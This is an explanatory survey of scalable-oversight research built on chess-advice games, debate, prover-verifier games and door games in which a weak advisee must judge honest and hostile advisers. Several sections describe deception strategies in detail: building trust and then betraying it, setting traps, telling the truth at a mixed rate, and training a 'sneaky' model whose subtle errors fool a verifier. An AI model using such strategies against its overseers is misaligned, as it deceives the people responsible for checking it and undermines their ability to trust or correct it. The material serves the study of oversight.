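# Chess-advice games and debate as tests of how to oversee stronger AI

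## The oversight problem and its chess model

Scalable oversight refers to methods that people, or weaker AI models, can use to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Chess-advice games model this problem on a small scale. A weak player must choose a move after receiving suggestions from much stronger advisers, without knowing which of them want the player to win. Researchers have proposed and played such games since 2020. In a larger family of experiments, people or weak AI models judge arguments from stronger parties.

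In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) give "How do we cure cancer?" as an example of what people would ask a very powerful AI. Suppose a hospital's researchers ask this, and the system returns a treatment plan with a long justification. They can check parts of it, such as a dosage or a known reaction, but not the whole, since people who could do that would hardly have needed to ask. They also don't know whether training gave the system aims that match their own. Patients will die if the hospital rejects a sound plan, and may die if it follows one with a hidden flaw.

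Ordinary supervision does not have this problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a machine can learn them by imitation. Other tasks are beyond the person's abilities but easy to judge on sight, such as a robot doing a backflip. In a third group, which includes the cancer plan, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to detect.

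A common way of training language models depends on that kind of judgement. People score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that when the scorers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write that for this practice to continue, human feedback has to stay accurate even after AI systems pass expert level.

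The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. Amodei and colleagues introduced the problem in 2016 as how to align a model's training when human oversight is limited. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues shifted the focus to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which is the problem the chess games model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and adds that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Undocumented use is possible. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the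 result. The evidence on which forms of this delegation work comes mostly from small experiments.

### Advisee, adviser and opponent

The chess model keeps the structure of the hospital's problem without the medicine. The advisee, the weaker player, hears the advice and makes every final choice, as the human overseer would. The adviser represents the AI system and is a much stronger player, human or machine, who can recommend moves but cannot make them. An honest adviser wants the advisee to win, while a hostile one wants the advisee to lose. The advisee knows that hostile advisers exist, and may even know how common they are, but does not know whether a given adviser is one.

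The opponent represents the difficulty of the task, which in the hospital's case is the cancer. The result of the game is the ground truth, and an experimenter needs no expert panel to determine it because chess has fixed rules for a win, a draw or a loss. The hospital might wait years for a comparable result, and could not undo the treatment.

The chess model needs an opponent to give the advisee a reason to take advice. If the advisee were scored only on whether a liar fooled them, the best policy would be to refuse all advice. No liar would ever succeed, and we would learn nothing about how to use a strong adviser. With an opponent, an advisee who ignores everyone has to win the game alone. Their score when they do this is the unaided baseline, and advice has helped only if they beat that score.

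The opponent's strength therefore matters. Miller and colleagues suggest making the advisee and opponent about equal, so that any benefit from the advice shows up clearly in the results. They also discuss how a much stronger opponent would spoil the test. A player in a near-hopeless position has so little to lose that even probably hostile advice is worth following blindly, and blind obedience is not a skill the test is meant to study.

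### Putting a number on the gap

Chess has a good measure of how much refusal costs. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength that changes with a player's results against other rated players. An average club player stands somewhere around 1500, most grandmasters stand at 2500 or above, and the highest rating any human has reached in slow chess is 2882. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which counts a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

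expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the 10 and the 400 as historical conventions from chess. For two equal players the gap is 0, 10^0 is 1, and each has an expected score of 0.5. For a player rated 200 points below the opponent, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the expected score is 1/4.16, or about 0.24. At 400 points below, the power of ten is 10 and the expected score is 1/11, or about 0.09. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table in its rating regulations, which also gives 0.24 at 200 points below but gives 0.08 at 400.

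An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.24 might win 24 games in a hundred and lose the rest, or draw 48 and win none. Ratings are relative to the pool of players that produced them, so a chess website rating and a FIDE rating are not directly comparable, even for the same person.

The formula lets an experimenter calculate whether advice helped. If an advisee rated 200 points below the opponent scores 0.5 with advice, the advisee has played like someone 200 points stronger. The rating gap between advisee and opponent determines how well the advisee can expect to do without advice, while the gap between advisee and adviser limits how much of the advice the advisee can check. An experimenter can widen one gap without changing the other, which is seldom possible in real oversight problems. Engels and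 colleagues use Elo points outside chess to express how much stronger an AI system is than the model assigned to guard against it.

### Reading moves and evaluations

Readers need to know very little chess to follow the games. Each square has a letter for its column, a to h from White's left, and a number for its row, 1 to 8 from White's side of the board. A written move gives the piece's initial and the square where it lands: Qd5 is a queen move to d5, and Nf3 is a knight move to f3. Knights use N because K is for the king. Pawns have no initial, so e4 is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, + a check, # checkmate, and O-O castling, a joint move of king and rook. The sequence 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 means both sides push a pawn to the middle, White attacks Black's pawn with a knight, and Black defends it with a knight.

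Chess programs, known as engines, score each position in pawns, with a positive number if White stands better and a negative one if Black does. An evaluation of +2 traditionally meant that White had an advantage worth about two extra pawns, on a scale where a knight counts for three and a rook for five. In late 2022, the developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, tied the number to results instead. An evaluation of +1 now means that White has a 50% chance of beating an equally strong engine, with nearly all the remaining games drawn. At +2, White is almost certain to win a game between such engines.

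It is much less between people. The chess site Lichess has its own formula for turning an evaluation into a winning percentage, quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, and at +2 it gives about 68%. That figure is rough. The thread leaves open whether the formula had kept pace with newer versions of Stockfish, and a later analysis, *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, notes that the formula is based on games by players rated 2300 on the site and so understates how reliably grandmasters convert an advantage. Still, a position that is winning for the adviser can be hard for the advisee, who may have to find some of the following moves alone, and an honest adviser who doesn't realize this could do real damage.

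IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, and engines are now much further ahead of people. Stockfish's developers say it is almost impossible to place their engine on a human rating scale, because a human would first need at least a handful of draws and wins against it. To make games competitive, people now play engines that start with a piece missing. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* on two fast matches between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and versions of the engine Leela. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when the engine began each game without a knight, and 9.5 to 4.5 when it began without a rook.

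Fast games favor engines over humans, so slow games are better evidence of an engine's strength. In November 2025, a group of strong club players and masters in Jerusalem, rated from 1900 to 2463, played the chess engine Leela with 90 minutes each and prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed on home computers, one of which handled up to twelve games at once. In the 31 games it started a rook down, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97% on Lichess's measure.

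Anyone with a good home computer can have a superhuman chess adviser, whereas researchers have no comparable adviser for medicine or law. But an ordinary engine such as Stockfish can't hold a conversation. It outputs evaluations and best moves, with no reasons and no deception, so experimenters who want advisers that argue or lie have to find them elsewhere or build them.

### Oracles, debate and consultancy

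Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warn in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an oracle may still do harm by manipulating its users through the content of its answers.

In a debate, two equally capable parties argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who then decides. Irving and colleagues proposed debate hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

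In a consultancy, the judge hears only one expert. The experimenters assign that expert to argue for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues compare judges' accuracy in consultancy and debate to measure what a second, opposing expert contributes.

Some of the chess games resemble consultancy and others resemble debate. In its basic form, the 2020 proposal gives the advisee one oracle of unknown loyalty, much as consultancy gives a judge one expert who may be arguing for a falsehood. The games that volunteers played in 2023 had one honest adviser and two liars, which is closer to debate. Debate experiments have no opponent like the one in chess. The challenge comes from the difficulty of the question, and Kenton and colleagues measure the unaided baseline by having the judge answer without help from the stronger model. A judge also chooses only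 once, between two answers, while a chess player makes dozens of choices, each of which affects the rest of the game.

Both kinds of experiment test whether a weaker party can score above its unaided baseline using advice it cannot trust, some of which is meant to make it fail. They also test how much skill the weaker party needs. Irving and colleagues give a reason for pessimism about the skill needed. If AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself, shows someone a move in Go, that person cannot judge it directly unless they are roughly as strong as AlphaZero. If advisees could only judge moves directly, they would need to be nearly as strong as their advisers, and overseeing much stronger systems would be out of reach. The hope is that an advisee who cannot judge a move can still judge something easier, such as an explanation of it or a rival adviser's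 objection.

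## A 2020 proposal for honest and hostile chess oracles

Miller and colleagues designed their chess experiment but did not run it. They published the design hoping that someone concerned about AI alignment would train the four chess programs it requires.

A random draw at the start gives the advisee either an honest oracle ("friendly" in the paper) or a hostile one ("anti-aligned") for the whole game. The advisee knows the odds but not the outcome, and a hostile oracle is likely enough that always ignoring the advice works better than always following it.

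Some arithmetic shows how bad that is. Let p be the probability that the oracle is honest and b the advisee's unaided baseline. Let H be the advisee's expected score from obeying an honest oracle all game, and L the score from obeying a hostile one. Blind obedience then has an expected score of pH + (1 − p)L, which beats b only if

p > (b − L)/(H − L)

If the advisee and the opponent are equally strong, b is 0.5. An advisee who copies every move of a superhuman honest oracle should win nearly every game, so H is close to 1. One who copies a superhuman saboteur should lose nearly every game, so L is close to 0. The break-even point is then about 0.5, which means that ignoring the advice works better than obeying it whenever fewer than half the oracles are honest.

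Suppose 30% of the oracles are honest. An advisee that always follows the advice would score 0.3, and one that always plays alone would score 0.5. An advisee that could tell at once which kind of oracle it had, and that followed the honest ones and played alone otherwise, would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. No real advisee can do that, but one that judges the advice well might score between 0.5 and 0.65.

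In the 2021 workshop version of the paper, Miller and colleagues write that the oracle approach to AI safety would be less likely to be useful if the best policy turned out to be ignoring the oracle every time. If the best policy were to follow only advice that the advisee understands, comprehensibility might be the key to handling much more powerful oracles. They also want to know what happens when the skill gap widens, messages get longer, or the advisee can ask questions.

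### Training the four players

The training method is self-play, which produced AlphaZero. In a 100-game match announced in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws. Miller and colleagues hope that self-play would also produce ways of giving and handling advice that are far better than any a person could write down. The hostile oracle would be rewarded when the advisee lost, so it would learn to give whatever advice made the advisee lose, without anyone having to program it to lie.

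The opponent trains first, by playing against itself. It learns nothing from its later games against the advisee, so it never adapts to the existence of oracles. If it did, the oracles would have to account for what the opponent believed about them, and the game would be much harder to analyze. The game would also be a worse model of the intended use. A cancer does not change its behavior because a doctor has consulted an oracle, and people will probably ask a powerful oracle about the natural world before they ask it to defeat a rival.

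The advisee and the two oracles then train together. The program picks an oracle at random, using the chosen odds, and that oracle sends the advisee a message before every move. A win for the advisee rewards the advisee and the honest oracle, while a loss rewards the hostile one. Over millions of games, the advisee learns which messages to act on, and the oracles learn what persuades it. The oracles stay stronger than the advisee because they have more computing power.

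A message could be one suggested move, several moves, or moves with reasons. An advisee given a single move can only compare it with its own view of the position. Reasons give the advisee more to check, but they also give a hostile oracle more ways to mislead it. Miller and colleagues leave open what form the reasons would take. An advisee that is a program could use a list of expected replies, but a human would want an explanation in words, which a program doesn't learn to produce through self-play from the rules of chess.

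The advisee and opponent can start as copies of one trained chess program. But the advisee's own chess will probably change while it trains with the oracles, so the two may no longer be equally strong afterwards. Miller and colleagues would test them against each other without oracles and adjust their computing power until they were equal.

### The listening threshold and the commit-first check

After training, the experimenters look for the probability of honesty below which the advisee ignores the oracle altogether. Miller and colleagues give 40% and 20% as possible thresholds, and 40% would be the worse result.

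Both numbers are below 50%, the share of honest oracles at which always following the advice breaks even. An advisee that still gains from advice when only 30% of oracles are honest must therefore sometimes tell good advice from bad. The threshold doesn't show how much the advisee gains, so the experimenters would need the scores as well. An advisee could keep listening when 25% of oracles are honest and score only 0.51.

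Incomplete training could bias the threshold in either direction. If the advisee learns early on to ignore the oracles, they can't influence the game and have no reason to improve their messages, so all three may stay stuck even though listening could have helped. If the hostile oracle hasn't learned to lie well, the advisee will look better at handling liars than it is. Researchers would have to repeat the training many times before they could trust the threshold.

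Researchers also need a way to tell whether the advice influences the advisee, since an advisee that plays the oracle's move might have chosen it anyway. Miller and colleagues suggest making the advisee pick a move before it sees the advice. It can then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed. If it picks Nf3, reads a message proposing Qd5, and plays Qd5, the advice changed its choice. A strong engine could then evaluate both moves to show whether the switch helped.

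A good objection to Nf3 might lead the advisee to a third move that neither it nor the oracle had suggested, but the restriction forbids that move. An experiment with this check would therefore miss some of the value of warnings, which may be the easiest kind of advice for a weak player to use.

### Players with nothing to lose

A player in a hopeless position risks little by obeying an oracle. Suppose the advisee has lost its queen for nothing and would now score 0.02 on average if it played alone. An honest oracle could raise that to 0.3, and a hostile one would make the loss certain. By the break-even formula, the advisee should obey blindly if the chance that the oracle is honest is above 0.02/0.3, or about 0.07, so it should obey even if nine oracles in ten are hostile.

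An observer who saw an advisee listen at very poor odds might conclude that it handles liars well, when it isn't judging the advice at all. Enough positions like this would lower the measured threshold and make the result look better than it is.

Miller and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to record the advisee's estimate of its winning chances throughout the game and check that estimate whenever advice changes its move. Experimenters could then set aside the changes made in desperation. The other is to use a game in which a player's result can always get worse, such as a version of Go where the player tries to maximize the final score instead of the chance of winning. Unlike a chess player who is certain to lose, a Go player who is 20 points behind can still do worse by ending up 60 behind.

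### Why both oracles need to understand the advisee

Both oracles need to know more than the best move. Miller and colleagues begin with an easy case, an oracle that plays perfect chess and that the advisee knows to be honest. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, and this oracle always finds a move that keeps the current result. They guess that an advisee who followed its advice would beat a world-class human about 99% of the time, though they say the true figure could be 90% or 99.9%. To win more often, the oracle would have to steer toward the drawn positions in which people tend to make mistakes. It couldn't identify those positions from the rules of chess alone, so it would have to play against humans or study their games.

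A weakened engine is a poor substitute for a weak human player because it doesn't make the same moves, even when it loses as often. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human moves with those of Stockfish at several search depths, meaning how many moves ahead the engine looks. Stockfish matched human moves most often at depth 15, and more often at depth 1 than at depth 5.

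The hostile oracle needs to understand the advisee even better. It has to recommend a bad move at some point, but an obviously bad one would reveal that the oracle is hostile. It needs a move that looks good to that particular advisee but fails a few moves later.

An old opening trap shows how this could work. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nd4, Black's knight no longer defends the pawn on e5. A hostile oracle advising White could suggest 4. Nxe5, which takes the pawn. Black replies 4... Qg5, attacking the white knight and the pawn on g2. White can then play 5. Nxf7, which attacks Black's queen and rook at once, but 5... Qxg2 6. Rf1 Qxe4+ 7. Be2 Nf3# is checkmate. Castling on move 4 would have been better for White. The oracle has to expect that this advisee will make both captures because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the danger.

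The hostile oracle also takes a risk. If the opponent misses 4... Qg5, the oracle has probably helped the advisee win a pawn. If the advisee sees the danger in time, it will ignore the oracle for the rest of the game. Giving good advice first to build trust can also backfire, because the advisee may reach a position strong enough to win without help.

The honest oracle has to convince an advisee who suspects it, and a hostile oracle can say anything the honest one can. Recommending the best move may not help, because perfect play can look bizarre to people, especially in endgames. Miller and colleagues conclude that an honest oracle may need to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong to the advisee, which can mean passing over the best one.

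Later chess experiments support this. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues paired strong chess programs with a weak partner called Maia, which imitates the moves of human players rated about 1100 on Lichess. In one setup, a coin flip before each move decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult. One of the strong programs looked a short way ahead and took into account what the weak players were likely to do. Its team scored 66% against a team of Leela and an identical weak partner. Without partners, the same program scored only 14% against Leela.

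It won the team games by playing slightly weaker moves that gave its weak partner an advantage over Leela's. On a scale of 0 to 100, its average move lost 1.37 points of winning probability, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner lost an average of 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Hamade and colleagues found that part of this difference came from helping its own partner and part from luring the opposing weak player into mistakes. The same model of a weak player was useful for both, as one would expect if honest and hostile oracles need the same knowledge.

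These programs shared the moves with their partners but gave no advice, and none of them was hostile. In the coin-flip game, a weak partner could have to move alone in a position it couldn't play well. An advisee in the 2020 design gets a message before every move, but has good reason to reject many of these messages and must then choose a move without help.

Hamade and colleagues also found a problem for oracles that learn with a machine as their advisee. One of their programs, which had trained in games alongside Maia, lost when they replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength but a very different style. Oracles that have learned to persuade or fool a program might be much worse at persuading or fooling people. Miller and colleagues plan for the oracles to learn from games with human advisees later, but people can't play millions of games.

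### Two oracles at once, and tasks without a board

In another version, the advisee hears from both kinds of oracle before each move without knowing which is which. The experimenters can increase the share of bad advice by having hostile oracles make most of the suggestions. Miller and colleagues are especially interested in letting the two oracles argue in front of the advisee, who would listen or moderate. They note that this resembles the debate proposal of Irving and colleagues.

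A hostile oracle's goal can also differ from the advisee's without being its opposite. Miller and colleagues suggest an oracle whose only goal is to capture the opponent's queen at some point in the game. Much of its advice would be good, since winning the queen usually helps, but sometimes it would sacrifice the advisee's position to capture the queen.

Some of the proposal's other tasks need no opponent. For example, the advisee could choose the inputs to a mathematical function and receive the output as its payoff. If the advisee can easily calculate the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of the advisee's time. If the advisee can calculate the output for only some inputs, an honest oracle will probably look for the best answer among those, just as a chess oracle might prefer moves that the advisee can understand.

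The most interesting case is when the advisee can only estimate the output. Suppose it has a safe input worth 50, and the oracle suggests another that appears to be worth 60. The advisee should take the suggestion if it came from a random source. But an honest oracle would have picked an input that was better than it looked, perhaps worth 90, and a hostile one would have picked an input worth 0. If the oracle is honest with probability p, the suggestion is worth 90p on average, so the advisee should accept it only if p is above 50/90, or about 0.56.

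In the bridge task, the advisee tries to design the cheapest bridge that will survive a given stress in a physics simulation. A hostile oracle would propose changes that seem to improve the design but hide a flaw. The simulation settles whether the bridge survives, as checkmate settles who wins a chess game, but only for the stresses it includes.

### What researchers have built since

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that trained an honest and a hostile chess oracle with the same advisee, or one that measured the odds at which an advisee stops listening. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that collaboration between humans and AI was among the less explored subjects.

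Several projects include parts of the design. The volunteers who played *Deception Chess* in 2023 used human advisers. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a test in which people solve chess puzzles alone, with a human-written explanation, or with one from a language model, but no adviser tries to mislead them. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four copies of a language model choose chess moves together. They found that one deceptive member could ruin the group's play, but that member had been instructed to deceive and was no better at chess than the others. Outside chess, in *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) also instructed a model to help or to harm instead of training it to.

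The most similar experiment with trained models used school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions in either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role, assigned with equal probability. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The larger model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Each round began by training a new verifier, partly on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

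Over the rounds, the sneaky model needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. People working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at spotting the sneaky ones, though the second finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and with equal power the verifier did not become harder to fool, although Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

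An earlier paper, *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), gives a reason to include hostile advisers in training. Verifiers trained with untrustworthy partners learned to get reliable information from them, while verifiers trained only with cooperative partners were easy to deceive.

The verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment only grades finished solutions. It doesn't play a game, and it has no unaided score to improve on. Because the odds stayed even, the experiment also couldn't show when a verifier should ignore the advice it gets. But the helpful model did face the honest oracle's trade-off between being correct and being easy to check. It solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80% but wrote solutions that people struggled to check.

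Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by using one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The pair got 56.9% of problems right, almost the same as the solver's 57.0% alone, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The split may also work less well in chess, because a player who accepts a brilliant move still has to play the position that follows, whereas a correct answer in mathematics stays correct however hard it was to find.

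## Door games that show when untrusted advice is worth following

A chess advisee can judge some advice by looking at the board. Miller and colleagues also describe three smaller games in which the advisee can't judge the advice at all. It faces a row of identical closed doors, and the adviser knows what is behind each one. The advisee can rely only on the odds that its adviser is honest and some idea of what a hostile adviser would do. These games are simple enough to solve exactly.

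Miller and colleagues give a numerical answer only for the simplest game. The answers for the other two games depend on the size of the prizes, so the amounts and thresholds given for them are illustrative.

### One door and one prize

There are N doors with a prize behind one of them, and the advisee may open only one door. An advisee who guesses finds the prize with probability 1/N. An honest adviser names the right door and a hostile one names an empty door, so an advisee who always obeys wins whenever the adviser is honest. If p is the probability of honesty, obeying beats guessing when

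p > 1/N

With ten doors, guessing wins 10% of the time, so advice is worth following if it is right more often than that. Even if 85% of advisers are hostile, obeying wins 15% of the time. The advisee has little to lose by obeying because guessing rarely wins, and the same is true of a chess player in a lost position, who is unlikely to win without advice.

If p is below 1/N, the advisee might try to do better than guessing by avoiding the named door. Suppose there are ten doors, 5% of advisers are honest, and hostile advisers always name an empty door. The named door then hides the prize 5% of the time, and each of the other nine hides it about 10.6% of the time. Picking one of those nine is slightly better than guessing among all ten, which finds the prize 10% of the time.

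A hostile adviser can remove that advantage by sometimes telling the truth. Let x be the probability that it names the prize door. It needs the named door to be exactly as good as any other:

p + (1 − p)x = 1/N

For p = 0.05 and N = 10, x is 0.05/0.95, or one time in nineteen. The named door hides the prize 10% of the time, like every other door, so the advice carries no information. The advisee will win 10% of the time whether they obey, disobey or guess. An adviser known to be hostile would achieve the same result by naming doors at random. If it always lied, it would rule out a door, and with only two doors it would be as useful as an honest adviser.

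### Two prizes and the price of trust

In the second game, the advisee must open two of several doors. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The adviser names a door, the advisee opens one and sees what is inside, and they repeat this once. The advisee can therefore use the result of the first suggestion to decide whether to trust the second.

Game theorists distinguish two kinds of equilibrium here, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In a separating equilibrium, honest and hostile advisers behave differently, so the advisee learns which type of adviser it has. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave alike and the advisee learns nothing.

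To separate itself from a hostile adviser, an honest one has to do something that the hostile one could not or would not do. Declaring that it is honest isn't enough, since a hostile adviser would say the same. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the story, perhaps apocryphal, of Scaevola, a Roman who was captured while trying to kill an enemy king in 508 BC. He warned that Rome would keep sending assassins. The king had reason to doubt that many men would accept near-certain death, so Scaevola held his hand in a fire until it burned away, without showing pain. The king let him go and offered peace.

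The honest adviser does the equivalent by first naming the door with the great prize. Suppose there are ten doors, the great prize is worth 100 and the small one 10. An advisee who finds the great prize trusts the second suggestion too and ends up with 110, while one who finds anything else ignores it.

A hostile adviser could win this trust by naming the great prize's door first, and then name an empty one. But the advisee would already have 100, and the bad second tip would only keep the advisee from the small prize, which it had a one-in-nine chance of finding alone. If the adviser names an empty door first, it loses the advisee's trust, but the advisee then has to pick one of the nine remaining doors at random, which is worth 110/9, or about 12, on average. A hostile adviser would much rather leave the advisee with 12 than with 100, so it won't name the great prize's door first, and an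 adviser that does must be honest.

Following the first suggestion is worth 110 with an honest adviser and about 12.2 with a hostile one. An advisee who opens two doors at random gets 22 on average, because each prize has a two-in-ten chance of being behind one of them. Following is better than playing alone when

110p + 12.2(1 − p) > 22

which is true when p is above 0.10. An advisee should therefore follow the first suggestion even if almost nine advisers in ten are hostile.

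### A trap that works only on the second opening

The third game adds a trap behind one of the empty doors. The trap does nothing if the advisee opens that door first, but if the advisee opens it second, the trap does much more harm than the great prize is worth, say a loss of 1,000.

A hostile adviser now has a good reason to give away the great prize. If the advisee then trusts the second suggestion and opens the trap, it ends with 100 − 1,000, or −900. Both kinds of adviser name the great prize first, so finding it doesn't help the advisee tell them apart. If 90% of advisers were honest at the start, the chance that this one is honest is still 90%.

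The advisee must now open one of the nine remaining doors. An honest adviser names the small prize and a hostile one names the trap, so following is worth 10p − 1,000(1 − p). A random choice is worth (10 − 1,000)/9, or −110, because the advisee might open the trap by accident. Following is better when

10p − 1,000(1 − p) > −110

or when p is above 890/1,010, about 0.88. An advisee who was free to stop after the first door would need p to be above 0.99. In the game without a trap, the same good first suggestion was enough to make the second one completely trustworthy.

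When p is below 0.88, hostile advisers can't gain by always copying honest ones. Advisees would ignore the second suggestion, so the hostile adviser would have given away 100 and gained nothing. But if hostile advisers never copied, finding the great prize would again prove that the adviser was honest, and a hostile adviser would gain by copying. So as long as honest advisers name the great prize first, hostile ones must copy them only some of the time. If half of all advisers are honest, hostile ones can name the great prize about 13% of the time. Finding it then raises the chance that the adviser is honest from 0.5 to 0.88, where the advisee does equally well by following the second suggestion or guessing.

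Miller and colleagues write that this game has no separating equilibrium, but that seems to hold only if the advisee can't tell a safely opened trap from an empty door. The trap is harmless if opened first, so an honest adviser could begin by naming it. The advisee would lose the chance of the small prize but could then safely collect the great one. A hostile adviser would not want to copy this, because it would use up its own trap. Naming the trap first can therefore prove honesty if the advisee can recognize the trap after opening it. Otherwise, a hostile adviser could name an empty door first and keep the trap for later.

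The last two games differ in what a hostile adviser can do with trust once it has it. A track record separates honest advisers from hostile ones only if a hostile adviser would have to give up more to build it than it could gain from a later betrayal. The number of good suggestions matters much less, because even a hundred prove nothing if a hostile adviser could make them without giving anything up. A single suggestion is conclusive if it gives away everything a hostile adviser would want to protect.

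Chess usually resembles the game with the trap. One blunder can undo thirty good moves, so a hostile adviser can give good advice for a long time and still cause a loss. The adviser can also wait too long. In one game that volunteers played in 2023, a hostile adviser built up trust and then ran out of time to betray it.

### How people respond to a good record

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modeled people who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. In these models, the adviser benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and under some conditions then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

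Miller and colleagues mention that a hostile adviser does even better if the advisee wrongly concludes that the adviser is honest. Perfectly rational advisees would allow for this and would not be fooled on average. But in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) found that real people can be fooled in a game much like the one with the trap.

In the main version of the game, a sender told a receiver in each of twenty periods whether a hidden number was 0 or 1. The receiver then chose a value between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the hidden number, and learned what the number was. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more when the receiver did badly. A single lie revealed that the sender was a person. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other, so the obvious strategy for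 these senders was to tell the truth for four periods and lie in the fifth.

With perfectly rational players, hostile senders would use this trick only about 14% of the time. If they used it more often, receivers would stop trusting senders in the fifth period, and the senders would gain nothing from the four truthful messages that had helped the receivers. The actual senders used it about 28% of the time. Those who did averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

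Many receivers seem to have treated the four true messages as if a liar would have sent them by chance. They knew that human senders lied half the time overall. A sender who lied at random would tell the truth four times in a row only once in sixteen tries, so a receiver who reasoned this way would put the chance of facing the machine at

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8

But 28% of the human senders, or about 22% of all senders, told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth, while honest machines made up 20% of senders. After four true messages, a receiver was therefore more likely to be facing a human about to lie than an honest machine. Ettinger and Jehiel found that, among receivers who had seen no lie, 57% kept becoming more trusting through the fifth period, while 24% became more cautious in that period.

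These receivers had not been told what the human senders wanted. In other sessions, where receivers knew this, the trick still gave senders an advantage in the first two plays of the game, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant in the last three. These sessions are closer to the chess setting, because a chess advisee knows what a hostile adviser wants, and they suggest that practice helps receivers resist the trick.

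Luck can also distort an adviser's record. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) had people bet over 20 rounds on whether a lottery would come up black or white, choosing between two advisers. Both advisers saw the same evidence about the odds. One always reported it truthfully. The other reported it truthfully when the client had chosen it, but when the client had chosen its rival and the evidence was weak, it recommended the less likely color with moderate confidence.

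The second adviser was never more likely to be right, yet it won more clients in all seven studies (802 participants in total). An adviser whom nobody is following loses little by being wrong, and if it happens to be right when its rival is wrong, the client may switch. This adviser wanted to be chosen and did not care whether the client lost, so it was not hostile in the way the door games define it. But a chess advisee who judges advisers by results could make the same mistake, because the result of a move does not always reflect how good the move was.

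### Several experts with known interests

In the door games, the adviser can name any door without penalty, and the advisee can't check the claim before acting. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the original model, in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose preferences differ somewhat from its own. The sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. For example, if a contractor wants a client to spend a little too much, the client might believe the contractor's claim that a repair will be expensive, but not an exact price. The closer the two parties' interests, the more information the receiver can get. In the one-prize game, an adviser known to be hostile shares no interest with the advisee and conveys no information.

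Whether a second expert helps depends on what that expert wants. *A Model of Expertise* (2001) analyzes a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, a longer debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when a question has several dimensions, two or more experts can usually reveal everything together, however strongly their interests conflict with the decision maker's.

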